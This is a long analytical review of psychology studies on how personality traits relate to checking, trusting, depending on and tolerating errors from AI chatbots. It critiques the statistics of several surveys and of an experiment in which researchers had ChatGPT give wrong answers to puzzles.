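Even the verification part is broader than verification in the strict sense of comparing an answer with something outside it. Two of its five statements mention outside material, one about looking at the sources of AI content and the other about checking other sources or expert opinions. Two others are about checking whether content is reliable, or correct and clear. Someone could honestly agree with both after rereading the answer closely or asking the chatbot whether it was sure. The fifth is "I think it is important to check the accuracy of the AI information", which people can believe without ever checking.

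Words like "often" are another problem, because they refer to how many times people check AI answers, not the share they check. Someone who asks ten questions a day and checks one answer makes seven checks a week, while someone who asks two questions a week and checks both answers makes two. The heavier user has more reason to agree with "I often check AI content", despite leaving 63 answers a week unchecked. In Study 4, people who used AI more did score higher on verification (a correlation of .23). Lau and colleagues suggest that frequent users get more practice at checking, which may be right, but the wording of the statements could produce the same result.

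A questionnaire about a lasting tendency should also give similar results from one week to the next. In Study 5, 92 students in Singapore filled in the scale twice, a week apart, and another 122 people, mostly in their twenties, did so two weeks apart. The total scores correlated at .70 and .65. By the formula used earlier for trait correlations, about 75 of every 100 people who were above average the first time would be above average again after one week, and about 72 after two. Lau and colleagues call this good stability, but by the cut-offs they cite, anything between .50 and .75 is moderate. This may be partly because young people from similar backgrounds differ less from one another than adults in general do, which lowers retest correlations. Still, some of what the scale measures seems to vary from week to week. For example, someone who noticed a chatbot's mistake yesterday may well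 describe themselves as more careful today.

### The correlations

Lau and colleagues recruited the participants for Studies 3 and 4 through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. The figures below are correlations with the general factor. Affect is how often people felt good or bad over the previous six months, and social desirability is the tendency to describe oneself in an implausibly flattering way.

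| | Study 3 (376 people) | Study 4 (290 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Critical thinking disposition (Sosu's scale) | .70 | not measured |
| Need for cognition | .36 | not measured |
| Actively open-minded thinking | .20 | not measured |
| Openness | .21 | .24 |
| Extraversion | .21 | .21 |
| Agreeableness | .12 | .05 |
| Conscientiousness | .04 | .07 |
| Neuroticism | .06 | −.01 |
| Positive affect | not measured | .29 |
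| Negative affect | not measured | .11 |
| Frequency of AI use | not measured | .26 |
| Emotional attachment to AI | not measured | .28 |
| Dependence on AI | −.01 | .19 |
| Positive attitudes to AI | −.13 | .14 |
| Negative attitudes to AI | .11 | −.07 |
| Social desirability | not measured | .01 |

Need for cognition predicts the general factor better than the other traits do. About 62 of every 100 people who are above average in need for cognition would also be above average on the general factor, compared with roughly 56 for each of openness, extraversion and actively open-minded thinking.

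The lower half of the table helps distinguish critical thinking about AI from dislike of it. High scorers used AI more, and in Study 4 they also reported more emotional attachment to it. Scores in that study correlated more strongly with attachment than with any of the Big Five. Positive attitudes to AI went with slightly lower scores in Study 3 (−.13) and slightly higher ones in Study 4 (.14). The difference is about two and a half standard errors, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. One relevant difference between the samples is that Study 4 included only people who use AI, a condition that Lau and colleagues don't list for Study 3. People who dislike AI and rarely use it can still agree that checking it is important, and a few of them in Study 3 might have been enough to make the correlation negative.

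The results for openness and extraversion were almost the same in both studies, which is reassuring because many personality findings fail to replicate. But the same team ran both studies on the same website with people from the same country, so evidence from other teams would count for more. *Beyond AI Literacy* (September 2026), a review of ways to measure competent AI use, bases its account of the scale on the developers' own six studies. Other researchers have written new questionnaires, including one for Vietnamese learners of English, introduced in *Exploring Human–AI Distributed Critical Thinking (HADCT)*, that also has a section on verifying sources. Results from different questions can't confirm the correlations in the table, though they could show whether the general pattern holds elsewhere.

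### Verification on its own

The correlations for the verification part alone are the relevant ones for learning which people check AI answers. Lau and colleagues report these for the Big Five and affect, and most are smaller than those for the general factor. In the table below, each cell gives Study 3 first and Study 4 second, and a dash means the study did not include the measure.

| | Verification | Motivation to understand AI | Reflection on responsible AI |
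|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .13, .19 | .14, .19 | .14, .21 |
| Extraversion | .11, .14 | .21, .22 | negligible in both |
| Agreeableness | negligible in both | negligible in both | .15, negligible |
| Conscientiousness | negligible in both | negligible in both | negligible in both |
| Neuroticism | negligible in both | negligible in both | .10, .13 |
| Positive affect | –, .21 | –, .31 | –, negligible |
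| Negative affect | –, .09 | –, negligible | –, .22 |

Across the two studies, verification has an average correlation, weighted by sample size, of .16 with openness and .12 with extraversion, though the extraversion result narrowly missed statistical significance in Study 3 alone. Openness therefore accounts for about 2.4% of the variance in reported checking, and extraversion for about 1.5%. A guess that the more open of two people checks more would be right 55 times in 100, and the same guess based on extraversion would be right 54 times. The claim that open, extraverted people think more critically about AI fairly summarizes scores on the whole questionnaire, but it greatly overstates the difference in checking.

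Some of the drop is expected because the general factor is imperfectly related to verification. If a trait is related to verification only through what the three parts share, its correlation with verification should equal its correlation with the general factor multiplied by the factor's link to verification, which is .73 in Study 3. For openness this gives .21 × .73 = .15, close to the reported .13. The same calculation gives .14 for openness's correlations with both motivation and reflection, which matches the reported figures. So in that study openness was related about equally to every part of the questionnaire.

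Extraversion's correlations with the three parts of the questionnaire did not match the calculated values. These were about .15, .14 and .14, but the actual correlations were .11, .21 and close to zero. Extraverts differed mostly in wanting to know how AI works.

More neurotic people scored slightly higher on reflection, although neither result was quite significant, and people who often felt bad scored clearly higher. This may be because anxious or unhappy people think about harm more, and two of the four reflection statements are about ethical problems and who gets hurt. These people didn't report noticeably more checking, which counts against the idea that worriers are more careful with AI answers.

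No such breakdown is available for need for cognition or actively open-minded thinking. If both traits worked only through the general factor, they would correlate with verification at about .26 and .14, respectively. The estimate for need for cognition could easily be too high, because statements about trying to understand why AI makes certain recommendations practically describe need for cognition applied to chatbots. Much of the .36 correlation may therefore come from the motivation part.

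### Do extraverts ask other people?

Lau and colleagues had expected openness to be the only Big Five trait related to critical thinking in AI use, but extraversion was related to it too. They suggest that this is because critical AI users check answers with human experts and ask experts how AI works, which comes more easily to outgoing people. They add that extraversion was related to verification and motivation but not to reflection, which is closer to traditional critical thinking.

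This explanation is plausible, and some people surely do this. The colleague with the tenancy question, for example, might ring a friend who works in housing. But only one of the 13 statements mentions other people, and it is about checking "other sources or expert opinions", so reading an expert's article would count. That statement was also one of the least stable, with a retest figure of .38 after two weeks.

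Extraversion was more closely related to motivation than to verification in both studies, which suggests that asking people isn't the main reason for the link. The statement about asking people belongs to verification, and none of the four motivation statements mentions another person. The 27 statements in Study 2 included one about discussing AI content with others, but it didn't make the final version. When the researchers later asked 191 people how they had checked claims in the fact-checking task, they recorded only one who had asked a friend, although people doing an online survey alone have little reason to contact anyone.

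A more mundane and perhaps better explanation is that energetic, cheerful people are more inclined to say that they look into things, including AI. One of the extraversion items is "Is full of energy", and extraverts generally report more good moods. Positive affect correlated with motivation to understand AI at .31, more strongly than extraversion did. If extraversion and positive affect correlate at .45, an assumed but realistic figure, the correlation between extraversion and the general factor would fall from .21 to about .09 among people with equal positive affect. Lau and colleagues had both measures in Study 4 but don't report this analysis.

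### Can short scales explain the result for conscientiousness?

Studies 3 and 4 used the 15-item Big Five questionnaire, but in Study 3 the team used items from a longer version in place of five intended ones. Extraversion had a reliability of only .59, and similar measurement noise could be hiding a real relation between conscientiousness and critical thinking in AI use.

The general factor already excludes the noise from inconsistent answers to the 13 AI statements, so only the trait scores need correcting, which is done by dividing each correlation by the square root of the trait's reliability. For extraversion in Study 3, this gives .21/√.59 = .27.

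| | Study 3: reported | Reliability | Corrected | Study 4: reported | Reliability | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need for cognition | .36 | .94 | .37 | | | |
| Actively open-minded thinking | .20 | .85 | .21 | | | |
| Openness | .21 | .64 | .26 | .24 | .75 | .28 |
| Extraversion | .21 | .59 | .27 | .21 | .79 | .24 |
| Agreeableness | .12 | .65 | .15 | .05 | .77 | .06 |
| Conscientiousness | .04 | .75 | .05 | .07 | .83 | .08 |
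| Neuroticism | .06 | .78 | .07 | −.01 | .83 | −.01 |

Correcting for measurement error brings the correlations for openness and extraversion closer to the one for need for cognition, but barely changes the one for conscientiousness. Measurement error in the conscientiousness scale could reduce a true correlation of .20 to .04 only if the scale's reliability were .04, which would make its scores nearly random. Its reliability was .75.

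Sampling error is a larger source of uncertainty. Lau and colleagues give no confidence interval for conscientiousness, but we can calculate a rough one from the *p*-value. In Study 3 the estimate was .04 (*p* = .569), which is 0.57 standard errors from zero. The standard error is therefore about .07 (.04/0.57), and the 95% interval is about −.10 to .18 (.04 ± 1.96 × .07). So Study 3 is compatible with conscientious people being slightly less critical of AI than others, and also with a correlation nearly as strong as the one reported for openness.

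The same method gives an interval of about .08 to .34 for openness, which overlaps with the interval for conscientiousness. Lau and colleagues don't report a test of whether the two traits differ, and finding a significant result for only one of them doesn't show that they do. In Study 3 the difference is .17, with a standard error of about .10 if the two estimates are treated as independent. That is 1.7 standard errors, below the 1.96 usually required for significance. The difference is also .17 in Study 4, and with the two studies combined it is about 2.5 standard errors, so openness probably has a stronger positive relation to scores than conscientiousness does. Combining the studies also narrows the interval for conscientiousness to between −.04 and .15, so a weak positive relation remains possible.

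The content of the three conscientiousness items may matter more than their reliability. In the standard form, they cover being reliable, being disorganised and having difficulty getting started on tasks. None covers thoroughness or getting details right, which one would expect to go with checking. The sample may also include few careless people, which would give conscientiousness less chance to make a difference. Everyone in Study 3 passed all three attention checks, and careless people probably don't last long on a website that pays for careful answers.

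### One set of self-descriptions against another

All of these correlations are between self-reports given in the same sitting. People who think of themselves as careful will probably say both that they check AI output and that they enjoy hard problems, so the two scores can correlate even if these people never check anything.

Lau and colleagues tried to rule out the most obvious version of this problem with a social desirability scale, and found a correlation of .01. The scale uses true-or-false statements that few people could honestly call true, such as "I have never intensely disliked anyone". It is good at detecting people who claim to be faultless, but less likely to detect those who sincerely overestimate how much they check, and they are the bigger worry here.

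Some people also tend to agree with any statement they are given. Agreeing raises the score on all 13 AI statements, so these people will look like critical users. In the standard Big Five form, agreeing also raises the score on two of the three items each for extraversion and openness, but on only one of the three for conscientiousness. A habit of agreeing would therefore raise the correlations for extraversion and openness and lower the one for conscientiousness, which is the pattern the researchers found. It can't be the whole explanation, because agreeing also raises the score on two of the three neuroticism items, yet neuroticism had a correlation of −.01 in Study 4.

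The largest correlation in the table, .70 between the scale and Sosu's questionnaire, is inflated by shared wording, because the researchers adapted many of their statements from his. Someone who says they usually check the credibility of sources is unlikely to deny checking the sources of AI content a few minutes later. The correlation confirms that the two questionnaires have a lot in common, but it is little evidence of what people do when they use a chatbot.

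The wording of the items may also help explain why need for cognition did better than actively open-minded thinking. People describe their own habits on both the need for cognition and AI scales ("I would prefer complex to simple problems", "I try to check…"), whereas most items on actively open-minded thinking are about what people in general should do. Two self-descriptions may correlate more highly than a self-description and a general principle, whatever the underlying traits. Actively open-minded thinking did better in the first study by Haran and colleagues, which recorded how much people searched for information. Need for cognition might still be the better predictor of checking AI answers, but this comparison is biased in its favour.

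### Does openness add anything to need for cognition?

People who enjoy thinking also tend to be open, so the correlation for openness could be largely a by-product of need for cognition. Lau and colleagues measured both traits in the same 376 people, but analysed them in separate models and don't report how much openness predicts beyond need for cognition.

A rough estimate is possible with the correlation of .45 between the two traits that Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues found in British adults. When two predictors are in the same regression, the standardised weight for openness is

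(*r*₁ − *r*₂ × *r*₁₂) / (1 − *r*₁₂²)

where *r*₁ is the correlation of openness with the AI scale (.21), *r*₂ is that of need for cognition (.36) and *r*₁₂ is the correlation between the two traits. The result is (.21 − .36 × .45)/(1 − .45²), or about .06. With the older figure of .37 for the overlap, it is .09. The weight for need for cognition hardly changes, falling from .36 to .33 in both cases.

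The result for actively open-minded thinking is similar. Haran and colleagues found that it correlated with need for cognition at .36. Given that correlation, its weight drops from .20 to .08 when need for cognition is controlled for. On these estimates, either trait would explain less than 1% of the variance beyond what need for cognition explains.

The calculation probably understates the role of openness, because openness was measured with a noisy three-item scale and is compared with a trait measured by an 18-item scale with a reliability of .94. The calculation also uses correlations between the traits that come from other samples and other versions of the questionnaires. The Study 3 data contain all three traits, so a single regression could replace these guesses. Running it on the verification part alone would show which of the traits, if any, is associated with reported checking.

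## Surveys of trust, dependence and tolerance of AI errors

Conscientiousness, neuroticism and agreeableness barely predicted how critically people said they use AI in a survey by Lau and colleagues. These traits are more often linked to how much people like, fear, trust or use AI, or how they feel about its mistakes. Such feelings don't necessarily lead people to check AI's output more, since someone who fears AI may avoid it.

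### Liking and fearing AI

*On the role of personality in attitudes toward AI* (Rahman, AlShakhsi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 316 people in the UK and 323 Arab participants. The survey presented AI in four situations, which differed in whether people could choose an alternative to the AI and whether many others had already used and accepted it. It measured acceptance (the personal and social benefits people saw in AI) and fear (their ethical concerns and sense of risk).

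More agreeable people had more favourable attitudes in both samples, and more neurotic people were more fearful. People high in need for cognition were more accepting, as were those who felt in control of their own lives. Conscientiousness had more influence in the Arab sample and openness in the British one. Rahman and colleagues say the effects of personality were weaker than they had expected, and the four situations made little difference.

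People with a higher need for cognition see more benefits in AI, so a dislike of AI probably doesn't explain why they scored higher on the Critical Thinking in AI Use scale. But acceptance here means a general opinion of AI, which doesn't tell us what people do with a particular answer. Someone who welcomes chatbots may still check what they say.

Other surveys have found similar results for neuroticism but more varied results for the other traits. *Do Personality Traits Impact the Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence?* (Babiker, Alshakhsi and colleagues, 2024) used a ten-item Big Five questionnaire and found that agreeableness and neuroticism were related to attitudes in its British sample. According to PsyPost's *How personality and culture relate to our perceptions of artificial intelligence*, people prone to worry saw AI more negatively in both a British and an Arab sample. Agreeable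 people saw it more positively only in the British sample, and extraverted and conscientious people only in the Arab sample.

These studies are less independent than they look, because three of the four people who wrote the 2024 paper also worked on the one by Rahman and colleagues. The link between neuroticism and a more negative view of AI is still the most consistent of these results, though Lau and colleagues found no matching difference in how much checking people reported.

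### Putting up with mistakes

People who like AI may still differ in how many mistakes they will accept from it. *I Can't Take This Anymore!* reports a survey of 331 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The survey used eight items to measure tolerance of hallucinations, the false or nonsensical statements that generative AI sometimes produces. Tolerance here means how acceptable a person finds hallucinations when using generative AI.

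They based their predictions on error management theory, which comes from evolutionary psychology. A person who is unsure whether something is true can make two errors, believing it when it is false or dismissing it when it is true. According to the theory, people lean towards the less harmful error. The usual example is that men tend to overestimate women's romantic interest, supposedly because missed opportunities harmed their ancestors more than false hopes did.

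With AI answers, the two errors are overreliance and underreliance. If *A* is the cost of accepting a wrong answer and *R* is the cost of rejecting a right one, it pays to accept an answer when the chance that it is right exceeds

*A* / (*A* + *R*)

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot about giving notice. Acting on a wrong answer would cost £900 in extra rent, while checking a right one would waste £10 worth of time. The tenant should then accept the answer unchecked only if they are at least about 99% sure it is right (900/910). For a birthday rhyme, where using a bad line might cost £1 and writing one's own instead of using a good one might cost £10 worth of time, being 9% sure is enough.

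The researchers expected personality to affect how bad each error feels. They predicted that conscientious, extraverted and neurotic people would be more averse to accepting something false, and that agreeable and open people would be more averse to losing something useful. They argued that extraverts care about their standing with others and so would hate to pass on a false claim. In signal detection terms, these predictions concern the threshold, not sensitivity.

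The table gives each trait's simple correlation with tolerance and its weight in a model containing all five traits, age, gender and education.

| Trait | Correlation with tolerance | Weight in the model | *p*, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | −.64 | −.37 | < .001 |
| Agreeableness | .60 | .31 | < .001 |
| Extraversion | −.57 | −.15 | .17 |
| Openness | .57 | .12 | .13 |
| Neuroticism | .44 | −.04 | .66 |

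The researchers conclude that conscientious and extraverted people tolerate hallucinations less, and that agreeable and open people tolerate them more. For extraversion and openness, they relied on a lenient cut-off of *p* < .1 and on one-sided tests, which only test for an effect in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests, as in the table, give *p*-values of .17 for extraversion and .13 for openness. The evidence is therefore much stronger for the claims about conscientiousness and agreeableness.

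Even the stronger results look odd. The model explains 56% of the variance in tolerance, whereas no Big Five trait explained more than about 6% of the variance in Lau and colleagues' scale. The reported effect sizes imply that conscientiousness accounts for about 6% of the variance that no other predictor explains, agreeableness for 5%, and extraversion and openness for less than 1% each. Most of the 56% is therefore shared among the predictors.

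The correlations between the traits are also unusual. Agreeable people in this sample were less conscientious (−.43) and extraverts were less open (−.51), although Calvillo and colleagues found that extraverts tended to be more open. If the signs for conscientiousness and extraversion are reversed, all six measures correlate positively. This would happen if many participants agreed with whatever they read and the items for those two traits were worded in the opposite direction from the rest. The researchers included attention checks and used a common test for bias, but that test flags a problem only when a single factor explains more than half of the variance. They couldn't publish the personality items for copyright reasons, so this explanation is hard to confirm or rule out.

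Error management theory is also about decisions under uncertainty, but the survey's scenarios told people that the AI was hallucinating. A low score therefore shows annoyance with known mistakes and reveals little about how well someone would spot a hidden one. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest a separate study of who identifies hallucinations.

### Can open people be both tolerant and critical?

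People higher in openness reported slightly more checking in Lau and colleagues' studies, and here they seem slightly more forgiving of errors. The second result may not be real, given its *p*-value of .13. But the two findings are compatible even if both are real, because people check an answer before they know whether it is wrong and react to an error only after they find it. Someone who routinely catches mistakes can still be relaxed about them.

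People high in openness may also have more uses for false answers. *I Can't Take This Anymore!* suggests that they treat hallucinations as raw material for new ideas. An invented detail does no harm in a short story, and someone who enjoys it there may still insist that a legal deadline be correct.

Conscientious people show the opposite pattern. They dislike errors but don't report noticeably more checking. They may have decided that a tool which needs constant checking isn't worth using. The researchers raise this possibility when they predict that conscientious people will look for alternatives that meet their standards. A questionnaire about checking wouldn't detect that reaction. Testing for it would require measuring tolerance of errors, reported checking and success at catching unannounced errors in the same people, and asking them whether they had cut back on AI.

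### Trust and dependence in three personality profiles

The studies so far treated each trait separately, whereas *Personality profiles and usage experience are associated with trust and dependence* (Zhang, Zhao and Wang, 2026) groups people by their combination of all five. In October 2025 the researchers surveyed 502 users of text-based generative AI, 72 in South Korea and the rest in China. Participants completed a 20-item Big Five questionnaire and rated their trust in AI, dependence on it, confidence in using it and critical thinking.

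The sorting method, latent profile analysis, assumes that the sample is a mixture of a few groups, each with its own typical trait scores. A computer estimates how large the groups are and what their typical scores look like, and then calculates how likely each person is to belong to each group. For a person with scores *x*, the probability of belonging to group *k* is

*P*(*k* | *x*) = π*ₖ* *fₖ*(*x*) / Σ*ⱼ* π*ⱼ* *fⱼ*(*x*)

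where π*ₖ* is the group's share of the sample and *fₖ*(*x*) is how likely those scores are among its members. Large groups therefore have an advantage. With shares of 73.5% and 13.5%, a person whose scores are four times as likely in the smaller group still more probably belongs to the larger one (.735 against .135 × 4 = .54).

The method doesn't settle how many groups there are. Zhang and colleagues tried two, three and four, and the usual measures of fit kept improving up to four. They chose three, partly because those groups were very clearly separated:

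- The Emotionally-Sensitive Type (65 people) scored high on neuroticism and low on everything else.
- The Well-Adjusted Type (371 people) scored low on neuroticism and fairly high on everything else.
- The Outgoing-Unstructured Type (66 people) scored moderately high on extraversion and agreeableness, in the middle on conscientiousness, and lower on openness and neuroticism.

They then split each group into heavy users, who used AI for more than 10 hours a week, and light users. They call this split "experience", but it doesn't measure how long ago someone started using AI. The table shows average scores, with trust and dependence on scales from 1 to 7 and critical thinking on a scale from 1 to 6. The number of people in each group is calculated from the averages that Zhang and colleagues report.

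| Group | Use | People | Trust | Dependence | Critical thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally sensitive | Light | 53 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Emotionally sensitive | Heavy | 12 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Well-adjusted | Light | 120 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Well-adjusted | Heavy | 251 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Outgoing-unstructured | Light | 42 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Outgoing-unstructured | Heavy | 24 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 4.7 |

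Among light users, the outgoing group trusted AI more than the well-adjusted group did and rated their own critical thinking lower, both by statistically significant margins. One might expect this pattern from people who take a friendly source at its word. Among heavy users, the outgoing group had the highest scores for both trust and critical thinking, which is harder to explain.

The outgoing heavy users' lead over the well-adjusted heavy users may not be real. There were only 24 outgoing heavy users, and chance could easily produce their lead of 0.35 points for critical thinking (*p* = .20) or 0.51 points for trust (*p* = .27). There is much stronger evidence for the large gap between light and heavy users within the outgoing group, which was 1.65 points for critical thinking.

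Zhang and colleagues suggest that practice gives people a better idea of what AI can and can't do, so they trust it more and feel more able to judge it. This is possible, and it fits Sperber and colleagues' view that a person can trust a source and remain vigilant. But the survey compared light users with different people who were heavy users, at one point in time. Outgoing people who already felt confident in their judgement may have been the ones who became heavy users. Zhang and colleagues also say the outgoing group probably checks less systematically, because of its lower openness and middling conscientiousness. That seems inconsistent with the group's high score among heavy users.

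A more ordinary explanation may lie in the critical thinking questions. Four of the eight are about evaluating sources in general, one is about confidence in telling fake news from real news, and only three are about information from AI. A sociable person who spends 15 hours a week with chatbots and feels skilled at using them could score highly without checking more of their answers. A habit of agreeing with statements is a weaker explanation for the high trust scores, since agreeing with three of the eight trust items lowers the score.

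The outgoing group trusted AI most on average, but the well-adjusted group depended on it most, with an average dependence score of 4.9 against 3.4. People can trust a chatbot and still do most of their work without it. The dependence scores are hard to compare between light and heavy users, because someone who uses AI for more than 10 hours a week almost by definition relies on it more.

The profiles can't show which trait is responsible for the differences in trust. The emotionally sensitive group had the lowest average trust (3.0), which agrees with the surveys linking neuroticism to fear. But its members were also less open, agreeable, extraverted and conscientious than the well-adjusted majority, and any of these differences could have lowered their trust. They also had the lowest self-reported critical thinking scores.

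### Routine use and the wish to understand

All of these researchers treated personality as the starting point. Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Think*, asked whether routine AI use might also change how people think. They surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities between April and June 2025. They didn't measure the Big Five, but one of their outcomes is close to need for cognition. This outcome, the need for understanding, is the drive to grasp why something works rather than settle for a correct result.

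In their model, trust in AI leads to routine use, which reduces reflection, the need for understanding and critical thinking in coursework. Trust was strongly related to use (standardised weight .64), and students who used AI more reported less reflection (−.66), less critical thinking (−.41) and less need for understanding (−.21). Students who enjoyed technology, were comfortable with risk and felt confident with computers used AI more, so the model also links these traits to lower engagement.

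Choudhuri and colleagues fear a "cognitive debt cycle", in which students hand over their thinking to AI, get worse at it and then need AI even more. Their survey can't establish that such a cycle exists. Students who never cared much for understanding may use AI more to save effort, which would produce the same correlations in a single survey. The researchers acknowledge that they report associations, not causation, although they often write about the "effects" of AI use. If they are right about the direction of causation, need for cognition scores taken after years of heavy AI use would partly be a result of that use, and it would be misleading to treat them as a fixed trait that explains how people use AI.

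Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. In this kind of model, an indirect effect is the product of the links along its path. The link from confidence with computers to AI use has a 95% interval from .06 to .14, and the link from use to the need for understanding is −.21. The indirect effect should therefore be no stronger than about −.03, but the reported effect is −.12. The interval for trust's indirect effect on reflection, −.54 to −.45, excludes the estimate of −.39. The general pattern may hold despite these errors, but the exact effect sizes are unreliable.

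These results seem to contradict two other surveys. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, heavy users rated their critical thinking higher than light users did (4.3 against 3.6), and people who used AI more often scored higher on Lau and colleagues' scale. But the surveys covered different things. Choudhuri and colleagues asked students how they think in their coursework, Lau and colleagues asked people what they do with AI output, and Zhang and colleagues mostly asked about information in general. A student who often checks ChatGPT's solutions but no longer works through the problems herself could count as a critical user in Lau and colleagues' survey and as disengaged in Choudhuri and colleagues'.

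### Are conscientious people reluctant to use chatbots?

Conscientious people might use chatbots less if they can't tolerate errors. *Highly conscientious people might hesitate to use generative AI models* (Petrova, 2026) describes research that seems to support this. In March 2023, Tingjun Deng, Dake Wang and colleagues surveyed 784 people in China who had tried ChatGPT at least once, mostly students and young professionals. They measured extraversion, openness and conscientiousness, and asked people how often they used ChatGPT, how confident they were with it and whether they thought using it improved their image.

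Extraversion was the only trait with a direct positive link to how often people used ChatGPT. Conscientiousness had no significant direct link, and the researchers suggest that cautious, methodical people may have been put off by the factual errors of early versions. The hesitation mentioned in the headline refers to this suggested explanation, as the study did not observe conscientious people hesitating.

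The indirect links point the other way. Conscientious people were more confident with ChatGPT. They were also more likely to believe that using it made them look good, and people who believed this felt more confident with it and used it more. A trait's total association with use is its direct link plus the indirect ones. For example, if each of three steps in a chain had a weight of .40, the chain would add about .06 (.40 × .40 × .40). Since the direct link was near zero and the indirect links were positive, conscientious people may have used ChatGPT slightly more than others.

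The findings on conscientiousness conflict less than they seem to, because conscientious people may see AI as useful, learn to use it well and still judge its mistakes harshly. ChatGPT had been public for only about four months when the survey was run, and a result that depends on the errors of early versions may not hold for current ones.

### What an attitude reveals about checking

None of these surveys gave people an AI answer of unknown quality and asked them to judge it. Suppose Amy accepts every AI answer, Rob rejects every one, and Sam can usually tell right answers from wrong ones. On a trust questionnaire, Amy would presumably score high and Rob low. Sam should score in the middle if the AI is right half the time, and nearly as high as Amy if it is right 90% of the time. A high score could therefore come from someone who has tested the system for months or from someone who has never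 questioned it.

A general trust score averages over tasks. A careful user who trusts a chatbot with grammar but not with case law might score in the middle of the scale, and so might someone who feels vaguely unsure about all of it. To study scrutiny, researchers need to measure whether people trust the AI more where it is more accurate, which requires knowing when it was right.

Attitude surveys are better at predicting who will use AI at all. Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, combined 40 studies and found that trust and attitudes predict whether people intend to use AI. So if agreeable people like AI and neurotic people fear it, agreeable people should be more likely to use it, even if both groups would check its answers equally often.

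### The people missing from surveys of users

In Zhang and colleagues' data, about 68% of the well-adjusted group were heavy users, compared with 36% of the outgoing group and 18% of the emotionally sensitive group. The researchers excluded people who had never used AI. Deng and colleagues also surveyed only people who had tried ChatGPT, and Lau and colleagues restricted their fourth study to AI users. These samples may have missed the most fearful people and those least willing to put up with errors.

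Selection of this kind can hide a real link between a trait and checking. In a hypothetical example, 60 of 100 conscientious people would check a chatbot's answers, compared with 40 of 100 less conscientious people. Half of the 60 conscientious checkers find the checking tedious and give up on AI, while everyone else keeps using it. A survey of users will then find 30 checkers among the 70 remaining conscientious people, or 43%, compared with 40% in the other group. The gap has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 3, and a researcher would probably conclude that conscientiousness has no effect on checking.

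The bias can also go the other way. If instead half of the 40 conscientious people who wouldn't check stopped using AI, perhaps because they felt uneasy about relying on unchecked answers, 60 of the remaining 80 would check. The survey would then show 75% against 40% and exaggerate the difference. The near-zero correlations for conscientiousness in Lau and colleagues' studies could therefore mean that there is no link or that selection hides a real one. The surveys of attitudes make selection plausible, but they don't show which people leave.

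Researchers could learn more by recruiting both users and non-users of AI, and by asking those who avoid it whether they stopped because of errors. They can also give everyone the same AI answers to judge. Such a study measures how avoiders would handle AI answers if they had to, which may differ from what they do at home, where they can leave the chatbot alone.

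## Experiments in which the AI gives wrong answers

Researchers can't tell from a survey whether people notice a chatbot's mistakes, because the researchers never see the chatbot's answers. In an experiment, they can decide beforehand which answers will be wrong and record how each person responds. Someone who examines the answers should reject more of the wrong ones than of the right ones, regardless of how careful they say they are.

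Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three such experiments and measured need for cognition in each. They conclude that people with a lower need for cognition surrender to AI more. That conclusion is hard to interpret, because a person can avoid a wrong answer by rejecting it or by never asking the AI.

### Offloading and surrender

Tri-System Theory adds a "System 3" to intuition and deliberation. System 3 is reasoning done outside the brain, by software that people can use whenever they like. Shaw and Nave distinguish two ways of using it. In cognitive offloading, a person hands over part of the work, as they might to a calculator, and fits the result into their own reasoning. In cognitive surrender, the person hardly thinks about the question and adopts the AI's answer as their own. One of the two colleagues would be offloading if she asked the chatbot which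 law covers notice periods and then read that law, while the other would be surrendering if he copied the chatbot's answer, "one month", into his letter.

On this account, surrender can be rational when the system is better at the task. The theory also allows for mixed routes, such as checking an answer and then adopting it.

Surrender and offloading differ in what goes on in a person's head, but the researchers distinguished them only by whether people used the chat and by their final answers. Someone who works through the explanation for a wrong answer and finds it convincing therefore counts as having surrendered, just like someone who copies the answer without reading the explanation.

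### Seven puzzles and an unreliable assistant

In Study 1, 359 people came to a university laboratory and solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Of these, 121 worked without AI. The other 238 had ChatGPT on the same page and could use it as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the right answer to about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always with a short explanation. For a puzzle like the one about widgets, the wrong answer would be 100 minutes, stated confidently.

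| | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Puzzles on which people used the chat | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| AI answers followed, once people had used the chat | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |

People who used the chat were only slightly able to tell right answers from wrong ones. They accepted 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones, and the difference gives a discrimination score of about 13 points. Someone who accepted every answer would score 0, while someone who sorted the answers fairly well might score 60.

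People used the chat on 52.8% of the puzzles with a wrong AI answer and followed that answer 79.8% of the time when they did, so they adopted about 42% of all the wrong answers (.528 × .798). This figure overstates the AI's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer anyway. Without AI, people got 54% of the puzzles wrong. The faulty assistant lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, so on balance only about a third of the adopted wrong answers (14 of 42) replaced a right one.

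Access to the assistant also raised people's average confidence rating to 77%, compared with 65% in the group without AI, even though about half of the AI's answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers from the AI were not significantly less confident.

### Which traits mattered in Study 1

After the puzzles, participants filled in a five-item need for cognition scale, a three-item scale of trust in AI and a 15-item scale of need for closure, the desire for a definite answer and dislike of ambiguity. They also took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The table gives odds ratios for each one-standard-deviation increase.

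| | Using the chat | Answering correctly when the AI was wrong | Following a wrong answer, once consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for cognition | 0.65 | 1.86 | 0.74 (not significant) |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.70 (not significant) | 1.96 | 0.23 |
| Trust in AI | 1.64 | 0.36 | 3.47 |
| Need for closure | 0.96 (not significant) | 0.84 (not significant) | 2.11 |

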